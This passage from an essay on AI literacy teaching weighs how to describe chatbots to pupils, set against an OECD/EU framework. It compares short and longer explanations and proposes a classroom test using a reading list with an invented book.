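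That last piece of advice could replace one misconception with another. A third of Searchlight's respondents already thought that programmers write the rules a chatbot follows when it writes. A pupil who replaces "it thinks" with "it follows its programming" avoids the person account but adopts the program account. "It calculates, using numbers that training has adjusted" would be safer and just as easy to say.

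The framework's introduction is more accurate. The official German translation, the OECD and European Union's *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), describes AI systems as using data to produce results that are statistically likely to achieve a goal or earn a reward. Unlike "predicts the next word", this description covers training on rewards. The introduction also calls spam filters and recommendation systems "predictive AI" and chatbots "generative AI", so a pupil who has learned elsewhere that a chatbot predicts words might well put it in the wrong group.

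The same passage states that these systems have no consciousness, understanding or intention. This goes further than Lin, who denies that models have human-like understanding but credits them with a functional kind, meaning that they use information appropriately across tasks. But the passage has a practical purpose. It cites a survey in which 72% of American teenagers had used AI "companions", and it warns that some had confided in a chatbot instead of a person. Pupils can decide whom to confide in without settling what understanding is, but they do need to know that a companion may give harmful advice and that what they tell it may not stay private.

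Some of the framework's activities hardly depend on the mechanism. In one, pupils plan a tourist's day in their home town and check a chatbot's restaurant tips against other sources to see which are out of date or invented. Morgan and Fischhoff would probably approve, because pupils are practising a decision they will face.

### One sentence and three predictions

A teacher might tell her class, "A chatbot predicts the next word from patterns in its training text." This is defensible as a description of the model's output, so it more or less meets Kvanvig's standard. Its effect on pupils depends on what they conclude from it.

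| A pupil's prediction | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It could recommend a book that doesn't exist. | Right | A likely-looking title doesn't need a real book behind it. |
| It can't do a sum that nobody has written down. | Wrong | Models can combine smaller steps, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with 36 and 59. |
| It can't tell me who won last night's match. | Wrong, if it can search the web | Software can add the result to the context. |

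The pupil's mistakes are reasonable. "Patterns in its training text" sounds like a limit on what the chatbot can answer, and nothing in the sentence separates the model from the product. A better version might be:

"A chatbot writes its reply one piece at a time, using what it learned from a huge amount of text and from practice at giving answers that people liked or that passed a test. It can solve some new problems, and some chatbots can search the web, but any chatbot can make things up."

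The new version still leads to the correct prediction and prevents the two wrong ones. The word "liked" also hints that a pleasing answer may not be true. Later lessons can explain tokens, attention or rewards without correcting this version, because it leaves open how the model works out each piece.

But it is 54 words long, compared with 12 for the original, and Kieras and Bovair's participants spent more time learning their model than it saved them. A teacher with time for only one addition could keep the short sentence and add "so it can make things up", the point that bears most directly on whether a pupil checks a source. The longer version can still mislead, because a pupil may decide that a chatbot that has searched the web must be right, although it can misreport the page it found.

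A school could find out which version works better by teaching each to a random half of a year group. A week later, the teachers would ask everyone the same three questions, then hand out a chatbot's reading list with one invented book in it and count how many pupils in each half noticed the fake.
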